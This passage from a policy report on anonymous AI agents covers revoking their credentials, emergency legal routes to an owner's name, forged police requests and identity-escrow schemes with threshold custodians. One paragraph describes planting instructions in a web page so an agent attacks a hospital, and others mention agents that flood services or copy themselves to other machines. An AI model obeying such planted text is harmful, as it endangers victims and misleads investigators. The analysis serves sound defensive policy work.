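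Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the MoLE design to automated agents and add the Moderator's name to the tag. They state that their system does not support deny lists, because controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymity. However, BLAC and Nymble show that a deny list can work without identifying the abuser. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that they want to stop websites from singling out individual bots. Any tool that can cut off a faulty agent could also be used to block an agent because it is unpopular.

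All of this work is at an early stage. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE but not a working group, and the drafts still leave many details undecided.

### Coming back with a new credential

Revoking an anonymous agent achieves little if its owner can immediately sign up again. South warns that letting any program register itself, as the Model Context Protocol has done, creates large numbers of anonymous clients. An honest owner can also undo a revocation by accident if her deployer's software requests a new credential whenever the old one stops working.

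Mozilla proposes tying credentials to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account, which makes it harder for a revoked agent to return under a new identity. If a new identity costs $5 and is revoked after ten minutes, staying active costs $30 an hour. That would deter many spammers but not a thief who is emptying bank accounts.

People can also collect endorsements in advance. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a user who can make X requests before each revocation and holds E endorsements can make X · E requests in total, or 1,000 if X is 50 and E is 20. They want each Anchor to limit how often it endorses the same person.

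Nymble shows how a revocation can remain effective for a while after the user re-registers. Its Pseudonym Manager derives each pseudonym from a scarce resource, such as the user's IP address, so signing up again with the same address on the same day produces the same pseudonym. A personhood credential would be harder to replace than an address, although its owner could still borrow or buy somebody else's. Re-registration is therefore manageable after accidental faults, where nobody is trying to return. Against a determined attacker, anonymous revocation can only limit the number of attempts and make each one harder.

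### Small groups, timing and behaviour

An anonymous agent is easier to identify when it belongs to a smaller group, and revealing attributes for population-level revocation shrinks that group. Suppose a million agents are spread evenly across all combinations of 50 model versions, 200 scaffold versions and 100 deployers. There are a million combinations, so each agent has a unique one. Together, three attributes that look harmless identify the agent as precisely as a serial number would.

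Agents can avoid this by keeping their attributes hidden and proving in zero knowledge that they do not match a published revocation condition. The proof reveals only whether they match the condition. Schlesinger and colleagues also suggest that browsers and other client software hold back credentials until enough users have them. This protects early users but means the system might not work in an incident soon after launch. A dishonest Moderator could also make the group look larger by listing fake Anchors, and *MoLE Protocols* leaves that problem open.

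Timing can also identify an agent. If an agent fetches a new credential and uses it a moment later, the Moderator can guess that the two events are linked. A dishonest Moderator can make the link easier to spot by controlling how long the exchange takes. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that agents and browsers set a time limit after which they do not present a newly issued credential. An agent that reached the limit would have to interrupt its task.

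Behaviour is harder to disguise. If an agent asks three marketplaces for the same rare bicycle in the same suburb within a minute, the marketplaces hardly need a shared identifier to tell that the requests come from one agent. Once it buys something, the seller also needs a name and address. However, hosted agents have one advantage over people in staying anonymous, because Cloudflare notes that agents on one platform are hard to tell apart when they share the same software and a small range of network addresses.

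Anonymous credentials can keep the revocation system from making an agent's owner easier to identify, though someone may still work out who the owner is by other means. The bicycle seller still learns the woman's address because it has to deliver the bicycle, but the forum and the pharmacy do not learn it just by checking her agent's credential.

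## Emergency disclosure of identity without a prior court order

Responders can usually cut off an agent without knowing who owns it. They need a name when only the owner can switch the agent off, when they have to warn its victims, or when police want to seize the machine it runs on.

Suppose the woman runs her shopping assistant on her home computer, using a model she downloaded, and it starts flooding a hospital's booking system. The hospital can block it, but it may go on to flood a clinic that does not check credentials. The responders have only her IP address, but her internet provider has her name.

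The provider may not have to disclose the owner's identity. It could phone her and ask her to turn the agent off, without telling the hospital who she is. If an agent has stolen logins, the services that issued them can warn their customers in the same way. Relaying a message is the better first step when the owner is honest and the provider responds quickly. Disclosure is harder to avoid if the owner is hostile, if nobody at the provider answers the phone, or if police need the computer before somebody wipes it.

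### Existing routes to a name

Emergency disclosure means giving authorities identifying data without the usual prior order because danger is imminent. Lawmakers designed the existing routes for cases like kidnappings and bomb threats. The table shows the status of these routes in December 2026, with the ordinary European order for comparison.

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Review afterwards | Status |
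|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Danger of death or serious physical injury | None | The company, which may refuse | Yearly count to Congress, for the Justice Department only | In force |
| EU order for a name, ordinary | Any criminal offence | 10 days | Judge, court or prosecutor | Notice to the person, who can seek a remedy | Applies since August 2026, with gaps |
| EU order for a name, emergency | Imminent threat to life or safety, directly or through critical infrastructure | 8 hours | Investigating authority, if approval would come too late | Judge, court or prosecutor, plus notice to the person | Same |
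| Budapest Convention, Second Protocol | Significant and imminent risk to life or safety | None fixed | Authorities in the company's country | That country may require a formal request afterwards | Not in force |
| ICANN urgent request | Imminent threat to life, of serious injury, to critical infrastructure or of child exploitation | 24 hours, extendable to 72 | The registrar | ICANN, through its contracts with registrars | Adopted but not in effect |

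The US Stored Communications Act restricts what communication and storage companies may tell the government about their customers. Under the emergency exception in the U.S. Code (2010), a company may disclose information if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company may also refuse, and no judge has to review the request before or afterwards. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, which summarises the current law, the Attorney General reports each year how many accounts were involved in these disclosures. The report must also summarise the reasons for disclosing message contents in investigations that ended without charges, but it doesn't have to do so for records such as names.

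The same section lets companies give customer records to anyone outside government, even when there is no emergency. The Act therefore makes it easier for an American deployer to tell a hacked company who owns an agent than to tell the FBI. The deployer's contracts or other privacy laws may still forbid it from telling the company.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, obliges companies to answer orders that an authority in one member state sends directly to their representatives in another. It has applied since 18 August 2026, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026). Normally a judge, court or prosecutor must issue or approve an order for a name, and the company has ten days to comply.

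In an emergency, the company has eight hours to comply with the order. Police or another investigating authority can also send the order without prior approval if approval would come too late and their own law allows this in domestic cases. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. Police who received a name after eight hours could therefore keep it for about 40 more hours before asking for approval.

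Emergency disclosure without a prior court order covers names, addresses, billing details and the technical data needed to identify a user, such as an IP address with a time. An agent's identifier could plausibly count too, because the definition includes technical equivalents. Most other logs of what an agent did would probably be traffic or content data, and a judge has to approve orders for those first, even in an emergency. Unlike orders for identifying data, these orders normally also go to an authority in the company's country, which has 96 hours to object in an emergency.

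The European Union treats a person's name as less sensitive than their messages. This is reasonable for an ordinary telephone subscriber, but less so for the owner of a pseudonymous agent. If services have already pooled their logs of everything the agent did, disclosing the owner's name completes a full record of the owner's affairs.

The European system also has gaps. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* reports that only 11 of the 27 member states had adopted the accompanying national laws by 24 July, and ten had published nothing. The 11 include Denmark, which is outside the regulation. If a company cannot appoint a representative because a country has not passed its law, authorities have nowhere to send the order.

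Requests between countries outside the EU are slower. Under the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), which supplements the Budapest Convention, police would send an emergency request to a 24-hour contact point in the other country, which would get the data from the company and pass it back. The other country must decide "on a rapidly expedited basis", with no deadline in hours. It can also opt out of emergency requests that seek only subscriber information, so it could refuse a request for only an agent owner's name. The protocol's ordinary route can take far longer. A company has at least 30 days to answer a direct order. If it doesn't answer, its government should serve it with the order within 45 days and give it up to 20 more to respond, or 95 days in all.

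Neither the Council of Europe's Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention nor the newer United Nations convention on cybercrime is in force. The protocol needs five ratifications (Council of Europe, *Japan becomes 2nd state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*). In November 2026 it had 52 signatories but only four ratifications (Council of Europe, *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*). The UN convention has three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

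Domain names offer another way to trace an agent. If an agent signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, the registrar that sold its operator's domain usually has the buyer's name. Since European privacy law tightened in 2018, most registrars have kept that name out of public records. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, sets the rules for disclosing the buyer's name.

Registrars can take up to 30 days to answer an ordinary request for registration data (Murphy, 2026, *Cops get special Whois access rights*). On 12 May 2026 ICANN added a 24-hour limit for urgent requests. Chew (2026) reports the triggers in *ICANN Adds Urgent Requests Requirement to Registration Data Policy*. A registrar can extend the limit in exceptional circumstances, but it must explain why and respond within 72 hours of receiving the request (ICANN, 2026). In 2024 ICANN's board had raised the concern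 that a response time of minutes or hours would suit urgent requests better.

The 24-hour rule will take effect only when registrars can verify that a request comes from the police. *Urgent Requests Follow-up* (Sinha, 2026) reports that ICANN has been working on authentication and response times in parallel since governments proposed this in October 2024. The GAC (2025), the committee that represents governments at ICANN, argued that the authentication system could start simply and improve over time. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports that ICANN now plans to test the two agencies' identity systems.

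### How often companies comply

Large companies grant most emergency requests. Meta received about 21,700 worldwide in the first half of 2021, or about 120 a day, and provided at least some data in 77 per cent of cases. Apple received 1,162 from 29 countries in the second half of 2020 and provided data in 93 per cent of cases. These figures are more than five years old, but they date from around the time both companies were answering forged requests.

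Non-emergency requests can have much lower approval rates. ICANN runs a service that passes requests for domain owners' data to registrars. In the service's first two years, to November 2025, registrars approved 26 per cent of more than 3,700 requests and denied 55 per cent, according to VPNLab.io's *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026). The comparison is loose because only 16 per cent of those requests came from law enforcement, and many others came from lawyers and brand owners.

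The new European orders may be far more numerous. HaystackID quotes Ireland's justice minister, who expected companies represented in Ireland alone to receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year. He did not say how many would be emergencies, but even if only 1 per cent of 200,000 were, staff would face five or six a day, each with an eight-hour deadline.

### Forged emergencies

A company that has to answer quickly has little time to check who is asking. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that in mid-2021 Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police. A hacker would take over a police officer's email account and send a request saying that somebody would be hurt if the company waited for a court order. The message came from a real police address, and refusing a genuine request could have led to someone's death.

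In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using hacked American and foreign government email accounts to send fraudulent emergency requests, and that some were selling access to such accounts. PayPal refused one such request, which cited an invented child-trafficking investigation.

Many companies now make police use a dedicated portal instead of accepting requests by email. Kodex, which runs such portals, told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2024 that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in the previous year and that 485 of them, about 30 per cent, had failed a second check. Some of those may have been genuine requests with faulty paperwork, so the figure does not measure fraud, but it does show how many requests a hurried employee might wrongly have accepted.

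A portal helps only if the criminal cannot log in to it with the same hacked account. Phoning the police force on a number from an independent directory provides an extra check and takes only a few minutes of an eight-hour deadline. ICANN was therefore right to delay its 24-hour rule until registrars can authenticate the police, even though obtaining domain owners' names remains slow in the meantime.

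A forger who wanted to find out who owns an agent could cause a real emergency, rather than invent one as he must to obtain data from Meta. He could plant instructions in a page the agent reads, so that it attacks a hospital in front of witnesses. His request would then describe true events and cite a genuine identifier, so the company receiving it would have to check the requester as well as the story.

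### How well the triggers fit agents

Most of the harms considered so far would not meet the emergency definitions. An agent that empties 10,000 bank accounts puts nobody in imminent physical danger, and as far as published reports show, neither did the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The ordinary European deadline of ten days is longer than the nine days Hugging Face and OpenAI took to identify the source of that intrusion without any order.

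Damage to critical infrastructure can qualify as an emergency in Europe, but only if it threatens people's lives or safety, for example by cutting off basic supplies. An agent that shuts down a water system would meet that test, and HaystackID notes that ransomware at a hospital can too. ICANN's announced wording covers threats to critical infrastructure even if they don't endanger anyone.

The requirement that a threat be "imminent" works poorly for faults that spread. An agent that has copied itself to five machines may not have hurt anyone yet, so police would struggle to show an imminent threat at the point when finding its owner would help most. American law is more flexible because the danger need not be imminent, as long as it requires disclosure without delay.

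The European rules are even harder to apply to accidents. The European Union allows these orders only in proceedings about a specific offence already committed, and an emergency request under the Budapest protocol must also name the offence. Attacks on computers are generally crimes only if somebody intends them. If the woman's agent floods the hospital by mistake, there may be no offence to name, however dangerous the result. The American exception can apply in an emergency even if no crime has been committed.

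### Tracing an owner through several companies

Police may have to go through several companies to identify an agent's owner. Chan and colleagues mention chains in which one deployer runs a system for another, which modifies it and offers it to users, but leave them for future work. Suppose a hospital sees an attack coming from a rented server. The cloud company knows which business rents the server, that business knows which firm's agents it runs, and only that firm knows the principal. Police need each company's answer to know where to send the next request, so they cannot send all three at once. If each company takes the full eight hours, finding the name takes a day, not counting the time to write the orders. An agent that doubled every 54 minutes would have grown from one copy to about 470 before the first answer arrived.

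If an order is incomplete or unclear, the company can ask for clarification, which also suspends its duty to produce the data while it waits for a reply. The authority has up to five days to respond, and the company should preserve the data in the meantime if it can. An unfamiliar agent identifier could easily prompt such a request.

A credential could shorten the chain of requests by naming an issuer that knows the principal, so that police need an answer only from that issuer. But an issuer that only signs credentials may fall outside the European rules, which cover communication services, domain and IP address services, and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. The rules also exclude financial services, so police would need another legal route to a payment company that knows the owner's name.

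The company must also have the name in its records. European orders cover only data that a company already holds when the order arrives, and they don't require it to decrypt anything. If an issuer has kept no link between an anonymous credential and its owner, an emergency order cannot create one, so someone must arrange beforehand for the link to be kept.

### Requests from victims

A company, such as Hugging Face, is often the first to notice a malfunctioning agent, but it has no power to issue any of these orders. It has to persuade the police that there is an emergency, then wait for them to contact whoever holds the name. ICANN's urgent route is also limited to authenticated authorities, so a security company has to use the ordinary one.

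Letting victims demand users' names directly would be faster but unwise. Chan and colleagues suggest that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see a user's identity, and warn that it is hard to stop recipients from passing it on. A company could also pose as a victim to unmask a critic or a competitor's customer.

A victim can still ask the company that holds the name to pass on a message and keep its records. Police can require the company to keep the records. A European preservation order obliges a company to keep specified data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30, and in an emergency police can issue the order without prior approval. The data stay with the company, so a mistaken or unnecessary order does not reveal anyone's identity. Responders who expect to need a name should therefore have it preserved at once, before the question of disclosure is settled.

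### The risk that emergencies become routine

Civil-liberties critics fear that an emergency exception will become the normal way to obtain someone's identity. Police who can avoid seeking a court order by calling a case urgent have a reason to call more cases urgent. APDIGH's *Emergency Data Disclosure Without Judicial Review* makes this objection to a similar power in a cyber security bill. It accepts that the bill defines emergencies narrowly but warns of overreach because the bill requires no judicial approval, proportionality test or notice to the person affected.

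American law gives the critics some support, because its emergency exception for releasing records has, on balance, become wider. Under the U.S. Code (2002), a company could release records if it reasonably believed that there was "immediate danger" of death or serious injury. By 2010 a good-faith belief was enough, and the danger no longer had to be immediate. Congress had already removed the same words from the exception for message contents in 2002, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The exception did become stricter in one respect, since the emergency must now require disclosure without delay, whereas earlier it only had to justify disclosure.

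The number of requests is weaker evidence of abuse. Meta's 120 requests a day may mostly have concerned suicide threats, missing children and other real emergencies. Outsiders can't tell, because the published figures don't show whether the danger was real.

The usual answer to the lack of prior approval is to review the order afterward. The European version of this review is much better than the American one because somebody has to examine each unapproved order, but it has two weaknesses. First, when the order is for a name, the reviewer can be a prosecutor instead of a judge. Second, review can't make the agent's owner anonymous again, because police can delete the name from their files but can't forget it. Services, by contrast, can lift a mistaken quarantine and let the agent carry on as before.

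The authority must tell the person affected without undue delay that it has obtained her data and how she can seek a remedy, which helps her challenge the order. It can postpone or omit this notice for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must record why. An independent auditor could check those reasons and publish the share of emergency orders that reviewers later rejected. The public would have some reason to trust the police's judgement if reviewers rejected 20 out of 1,000 orders, but some reason to tighten the rule if they rejected 300.

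Penalties currently push companies towards disclosure. In the EU, a company that wrongly fails to comply with an order can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, while one that complies in good faith is not liable to its users for the resulting harm. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €20 million if it refuses a valid order, but very little if it obeys a doubtful one. The EU regulation sets no such fine for an authority that invents an emergency, and adding one would give police a reason to be careful.

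Limiting the data disclosed is the most reliable safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone's later judgement. An emergency order could be limited to the owner's name and telephone number, with an ordinary order still required for the owner's address, payments and other agents. That would be enough to reach the woman whose agent is flooding the hospital, but not to seize her computer.

The critics' position is strongest when services can already block an agent by its pseudonym. If they have blocked it and its provider has stopped the model, the danger has usually passed, and police can ask a judge for the owner's name as usual. The emergency exception is then needed mainly for an agent that is still endangering people from a machine that only its owner can reach.

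## Key escrow for agent identities

Key escrow keeps an encrypted record of who owns an anonymous credential. One or more custodians can reveal the owner's name, and they do so only under conditions set in advance. Cryptographers call this identity escrow. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to a 1998 paper by Kilian and Petrank.

### From enrolment to a name

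Suppose the woman with the shopping assistant enrols in such a scheme.

1. She shows her identity documents to an enrolment office, which checks them.
2. Her software encrypts her name with the custodians' public key. The office confirms that the encrypted name is the one it has just checked, signs it as part of her agent's credential and deletes its own copy.
3. At each service, the agent shows a pseudonym and a freshly scrambled copy of the encrypted name. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that the copy contains the name in a signed credential. The service stores the copy but cannot read it, and two services cannot tell that their copies hold the same name.
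4. After an incident, an authority sends the custodians one stored copy, with evidence that the conditions for release hold.
5. If the custodians agree, they decrypt that copy and give the name to the authority.

The scheme protects the woman only if the enrolment office really deletes its copy of her name, which is hard for outsiders to check.

The conditions for releasing an agent's identity can differ between services. In the formal model in Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers*, the user attaches a condition to each visit, and the custodian confirms that the visit took place under that condition before revealing anything. A forum might accept agents whose names custodians can release only after a threat to life, while a bank might require release after a proven fraud.

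### The Clipper chip

Many of the objections to escrow date from the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the chip encrypted telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, split between two escrow agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number (32 bits), the call's key encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). Police who had recorded the call took the serial number to both agencies, combined the two shares into the chip's key, and used it to recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

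In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round this while testing a card with a related chip. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until the field passed a check, but it didn't have the sender's key, so it could test only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a made-up field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could keep trying until the receiving chip accepted a field that was useless to the police, and still use the encryption. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and was voluntary.

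A service can't read the encrypted name, so an agent could attach random numbers instead, and the custodians would discover this only when they tried to open the record. A strong enough zero-knowledge proof prevents this. A 128-bit check would be strong enough, but an agent making 1,000 attempts a second would get past a 16-bit one in about a minute.

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the escrow system, at more than $1,000 a unit, and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw, because the key database was too attractive a target and the chip required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. The cost objection hardly applies to agents, which can do the extra cryptography in software.

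Blaze also reports that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 US wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. This suggests that police could manage without escrowed keys for calls. It is weaker evidence that they could manage without escrowed names, because police who tap a telephone usually know whose it is, while police investigating an anonymous agent may have no other way to identify its owner.

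### Escrow of names and escrow of messages

When calls for guaranteed police access to encrypted data returned in the 2010s, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper is mainly about the contents of messages and devices, and only some of its objections apply to names.

One objection to escrow is that it weakens forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each conversation's key as soon as the conversation ends so that a later break-in exposes little. Message escrow prevents this because someone must be able to recover old keys. Identity escrow does not expose the agent's conversations, but it has a smaller version of the same weakness, since anyone who steals the custodians' key in 2031 could read the encrypted names that services logged in 2026. Custodians could limit the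 damage by changing their key every month and destroying each old one after, say, 90 days, but nobody could then trace an incident discovered after the relevant key was destroyed.

Abelson and colleagues also warn that a third party who holds the key to a message can often forge messages too. Escrowing owners' names need not carry this risk, because the key that reveals a name is separate from the key an agent signs with. Someone who stole the first key could find out who owns an agent but could not impersonate the agent.

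Escrowing agent identity keys carries the same risk of theft and misuse as escrowing encryption keys. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers tapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone telephone switch. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Complexity is also a fair objection to both kinds of escrow. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing.

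According to Abelson and colleagues, engineers would normally store such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but the police's need for rapid access makes this impractical. Escrow is easier for agents because once services have refused an agent by its pseudonym, its owner's name is seldom urgent. The custodians can therefore keep their keys in a safe and take a day to decide whether to reveal the name.

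### Dividing the key among custodians

In *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn object that earlier schemes for anonymous signing depend on managers who are single points of failure. The manager who traces signatures can identify any signer at will, and the manager who issues credentials can create ones that trace to nobody.

Threshold opening limits the tracing power by requiring, for example, any three of five custodians to open a record. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the dealer hides it in the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 10, custodian 2 receives f(2) = 15, custodian 3 receives f(3) = 22, and so on. Two custodians cannot work out the key, because a parabola through their two points could start from any value. Three can:

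key = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so the shares give no hint of the key's size.

The custodians can reveal a name without assembling the key. Each applies its share to the encrypted name and returns a partial result, and three partial results together reveal that one name. Opening a single record shows who owned an agent on one visit to one service, and if the agent changes its pseudonym, its other visits stay unlinked. Earlier schemes exposed far more. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) examines "fair" systems in which trustees could reconstruct a user's whole secret key after a court order. Clipper's two agencies similarly released a key that could decrypt every call the chip had encrypted.

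Custodians don't need to learn the name. He et al. describe a 2006 scheme by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath in which only the law-enforcement agency sees the result.

The number of custodians required affects both speed and safety. If each of n custodians is available with probability p, the chance that at least t of them are available is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from t to n

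where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k custodians from n. Suppose there are five, and responders can reach each one within an hour with probability 0.9. Three of five then succeeds with probability 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or 99.1 per cent. The same formula gives the chance of abuse. If each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, three or more are corrupt about 0.12 per cent of the time, and could open records without permission.

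| Custodians needed | Reached within an hour | Average wait | Enough are corrupt to open a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 90% | 26 minutes | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 5 minutes | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 12 minutes | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 20 minutes | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 33 minutes | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 60 minutes | 0.00003% |

The average waits assume that a custodian who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in any given minute, and they exclude the time needed to judge the evidence. Three of five is better than a single custodian in every column, so dividing the key need not add delay. Four of five takes seven minutes longer than a single custodian on average but is more than 1,000 times safer. The added safety is worth the delay when the agent is already in quarantine, but three of five makes more sense when only the owner can stop the agent.

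These figures assume that the custodians fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that one flaw compromises all five, perhaps because they run the same software. The risk under three of five then rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent, and even requiring all five can't bring it below 1 per cent. A public holiday, a shared cloud host or the incident itself can also make all five unreachable at once. A 2 per cent chance of that would reduce availability from 99.1 to 97.2 per cent. If one government has legal power over all five, they offer no more protection against that government than a single custodian would.

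Honest custodians can also all make the same mistake. If all five rely on one police portal and a criminal has broken into it, each of them sees a request that looks valid, and the threshold adds no protection. Custodians should use different software and check each request independently of one another.

A scheme could also encrypt each fact about an agent's owner separately and require a different number of custodians to release each one. Two of five custodians might be enough to release a telephone number, so that somebody can ask the owner to switch the agent off, while releasing the owner's name and address would take four.

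### Making every opening visible

A threshold doesn't stop custodians from secretly agreeing to open records they shouldn't. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) addresses the problem that a trusted party may open everything without anyone being able to tell. It proposes accountable tracing signatures, which let users verify afterwards whether they were under surveillance. The manager has to prove that it traced correctly, and it cannot produce a proof of non-tracing for anyone it did trace. A law could require the manager to send every principal a proof of non-tracing within 90 days, so a principal who didn't receive one would know she had been traced.

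In the basic scheme, however, the manager decides when issuing a credential whether it will be traceable, and the user finds out only later. That suits surveillance of a known suspect but is much less useful in an agent incident, because nobody knows beforehand which agent will malfunction. The manager could make every credential traceable, but then each user would learn from the later disclosure only that a trace had been possible.

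Another kind of group signature lets the manager open signatures on a message only after somebody has reported that message. This would suit agents better, because a harmed service can make the report and custodians couldn't search records nobody had complained about.

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer describe a system for encrypted messages that aims to prevent secret openings as well as reveal them. They address two risks, abuse by the operator and theft of the escrow keys. Police with a warrant must record it on a public log before the system gives them access, and a cryptographic proof ties the access to the warrant. The log hides the target but shows the public that surveillance is taking place, so a thief with the police's keys could not use them secretly.

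One version of their system opens only messages encrypted after the warrant takes effect. This is nearly useless for an agent incident, because responders want to know who was behind something that has already happened. The second version also opens earlier messages, but it requires a form of encryption that had no practical construction when the paper came out in 2021. Custodians could get much of the benefit by checking the public log themselves and refusing any request that isn't on it. That again relies on enough of them being honest, but an auditor could compare the number of decryptions with the number of log entries.

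Publishing a warrant's details at once could warn a suspect. The log could therefore show a sealed entry immediately and reveal the authority and its reason after 90 days, when the principal would also be notified. The running total of openings would still be public from the start, so a jump from 20 a month to 2,000 would be obvious the same day, although a single wrongful opening could stay hidden until the details were released.

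### Automatic release

Custodians could instead agree on a trigger in advance, such as complaints from 50 services within ten minutes, and let software release the name automatically. This would save time, but an attacker who controls 50 websites could then unmask any agent that visited them. The attacker could also hijack an agent and use it to provoke genuine complaints. In either case, a person might notice that something was wrong before releasing the name.

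Some triggers for revealing an agent's owner don't rely on anyone's claim that the agent misbehaved. Designers of electronic cash found a way to identify a person who spends the same coin twice, and the method would also work for agents with a limited number of single-use tokens. Each token encodes the owner's identity number as the starting value of a straight line, such as f(x) = 7 + 5x, where 7 is the identity. When the agent uses the token, the service picks a nonzero value of x and the agent has to reveal f(x). One answer, such as f(1) = 12, gives no information about the identity. If the agent uses the token again and reveals f(3) = 22, anyone with both answers can calculate that the identity is 7.

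An agent that flooded a hospital with requests would run out of tokens and expose its owner by reusing them, with no custodian involved. But an agent restored from a backup after a crash might reuse a token by accident, and its owner would lose her anonymity because of a software fault. It would be better to encode the agent's revocation key, instead of the owner's identity, in the line that token reuse reveals. Every service could then refuse the agent as soon as it reused a token, and a person would still decide whether to release the owner's name.

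### China's two-agency system

A July paper by He and colleagues describes a national system that applies identity escrow to AI agents in China and was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. They work for organisations that run or helped to build the system, and their paper contains no operating figures.

The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including a face scan, and sends the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name. The center links that number to each agent the person registers. A service learns only that an agent belongs to a verified person. Neither agency can identify an agent's owner by itself, so a legal authority tracing the owner must get the reference number from the center and then use it to get the name from the ministry.

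The division depends on rules, because no technical control rejects an improper request. This is a two-of-two scheme whose custodians answer one after the other. If each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, both do so 81 per cent of the time, and the trace can take up to two hours. If each independently had a 5 per cent risk of being corrupted, the chance that both were corrupted would be 0.25 per cent. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the state can compel both agencies, so that calculation does not apply to misuse by the state itself.

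They argue that splitting the key between two agencies answers the *Keys Under Doormats* objection about concentrated targets, because a thief would have to break into both. This is right about stolen databases, but it overlooks that the same legal authority can be used to obtain both halves. A criminal with a hacked police account could request both, much as forgers deceived Apple and Meta, though they had to fool only one company at a time.

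The safeguards after a trace are weak as well. Each agency can log its own step, but no single body can currently combine the logs to see who was traced, and the person traced is not told. All of a person's agents share one reference number, so the center can build a profile of everything she has registered. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better, but say that it would mean rebuilding the national authentication service and that the state would still appoint the custodians.

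One argument for escrow in general is that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent's owner gives owners immunity rather than making them accountable. This overstates the case, because a deployer could take a deposit from anonymous customers or accept liability for the customers' agents, and victims would then receive compensation without anyone learning a name. However, a deposit wouldn't deter somebody planning a large theft or help the police catch them.

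The better part of their argument is a test for where escrow should be used. Escrow helps owners who have more to fear from companies than from the state, because it hides their names from every business their agents deal with. They advise against escrow where the state is the greater danger or courts can't restrain it. They decline to say whether China passes this test. By their own description, the system protects an owner well against companies but hardly at all against a government determined to identify her.

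### When the name is wrong or out of reach

Escrow can reveal only the name that someone enrolled. A criminal can pay or threaten another person to enrol, and the custodians will then decrypt that person's name instead of the criminal's. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, because every real-name system so far has produced one. Their own system makes this cheaper because it checks each person only once, so one recruit can register any number of agents. A dishonest issuer is worse, since it can sign credentials that contain no real name.

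The escrowed name in a stolen credential identifies the victim instead of the thief. If the logins that OpenAI's agents used in July had contained escrowed names, unsealing those names would have identified the people whose accounts the agents had taken over. Police who relied on the names might have searched an innocent person's home. Keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware makes them harder to steal, but an attacker who hijacks the agent can still act under its owner's name.

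A trace can also fail to identify which agent in a group acted. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connection also share its key, so the records lead only to the agents' owner.

Cryptography can't solve the problem of custodians in rival states. Abelson and colleagues asked whether data passing between the United States and China would need keys in escrow with both governments, and whether one or both would have to approve a request. If either country could open a record alone, each could unmask the owners of the other's agents, including journalists and dissidents. If both had to agree, each could protect its own hackers by refusing. Adding neutral countries doesn't remove the problem. If four of five custodians must approve requests, two allies can block any of them, and if only two must approve, the same allies can open every record.

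He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries. Identity escrow is therefore realistic within one country or among close allies.

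## Wrongful revocation, collateral damage and abuse

Anonymous credentials and escrow protect an owner's identity, but services can still refuse her agent by mistake. If a false alarm leads every marketplace to reject a shopping assistant, its owner loses the use of it even if nobody knows who she is. Someone may also cause such a refusal deliberately.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

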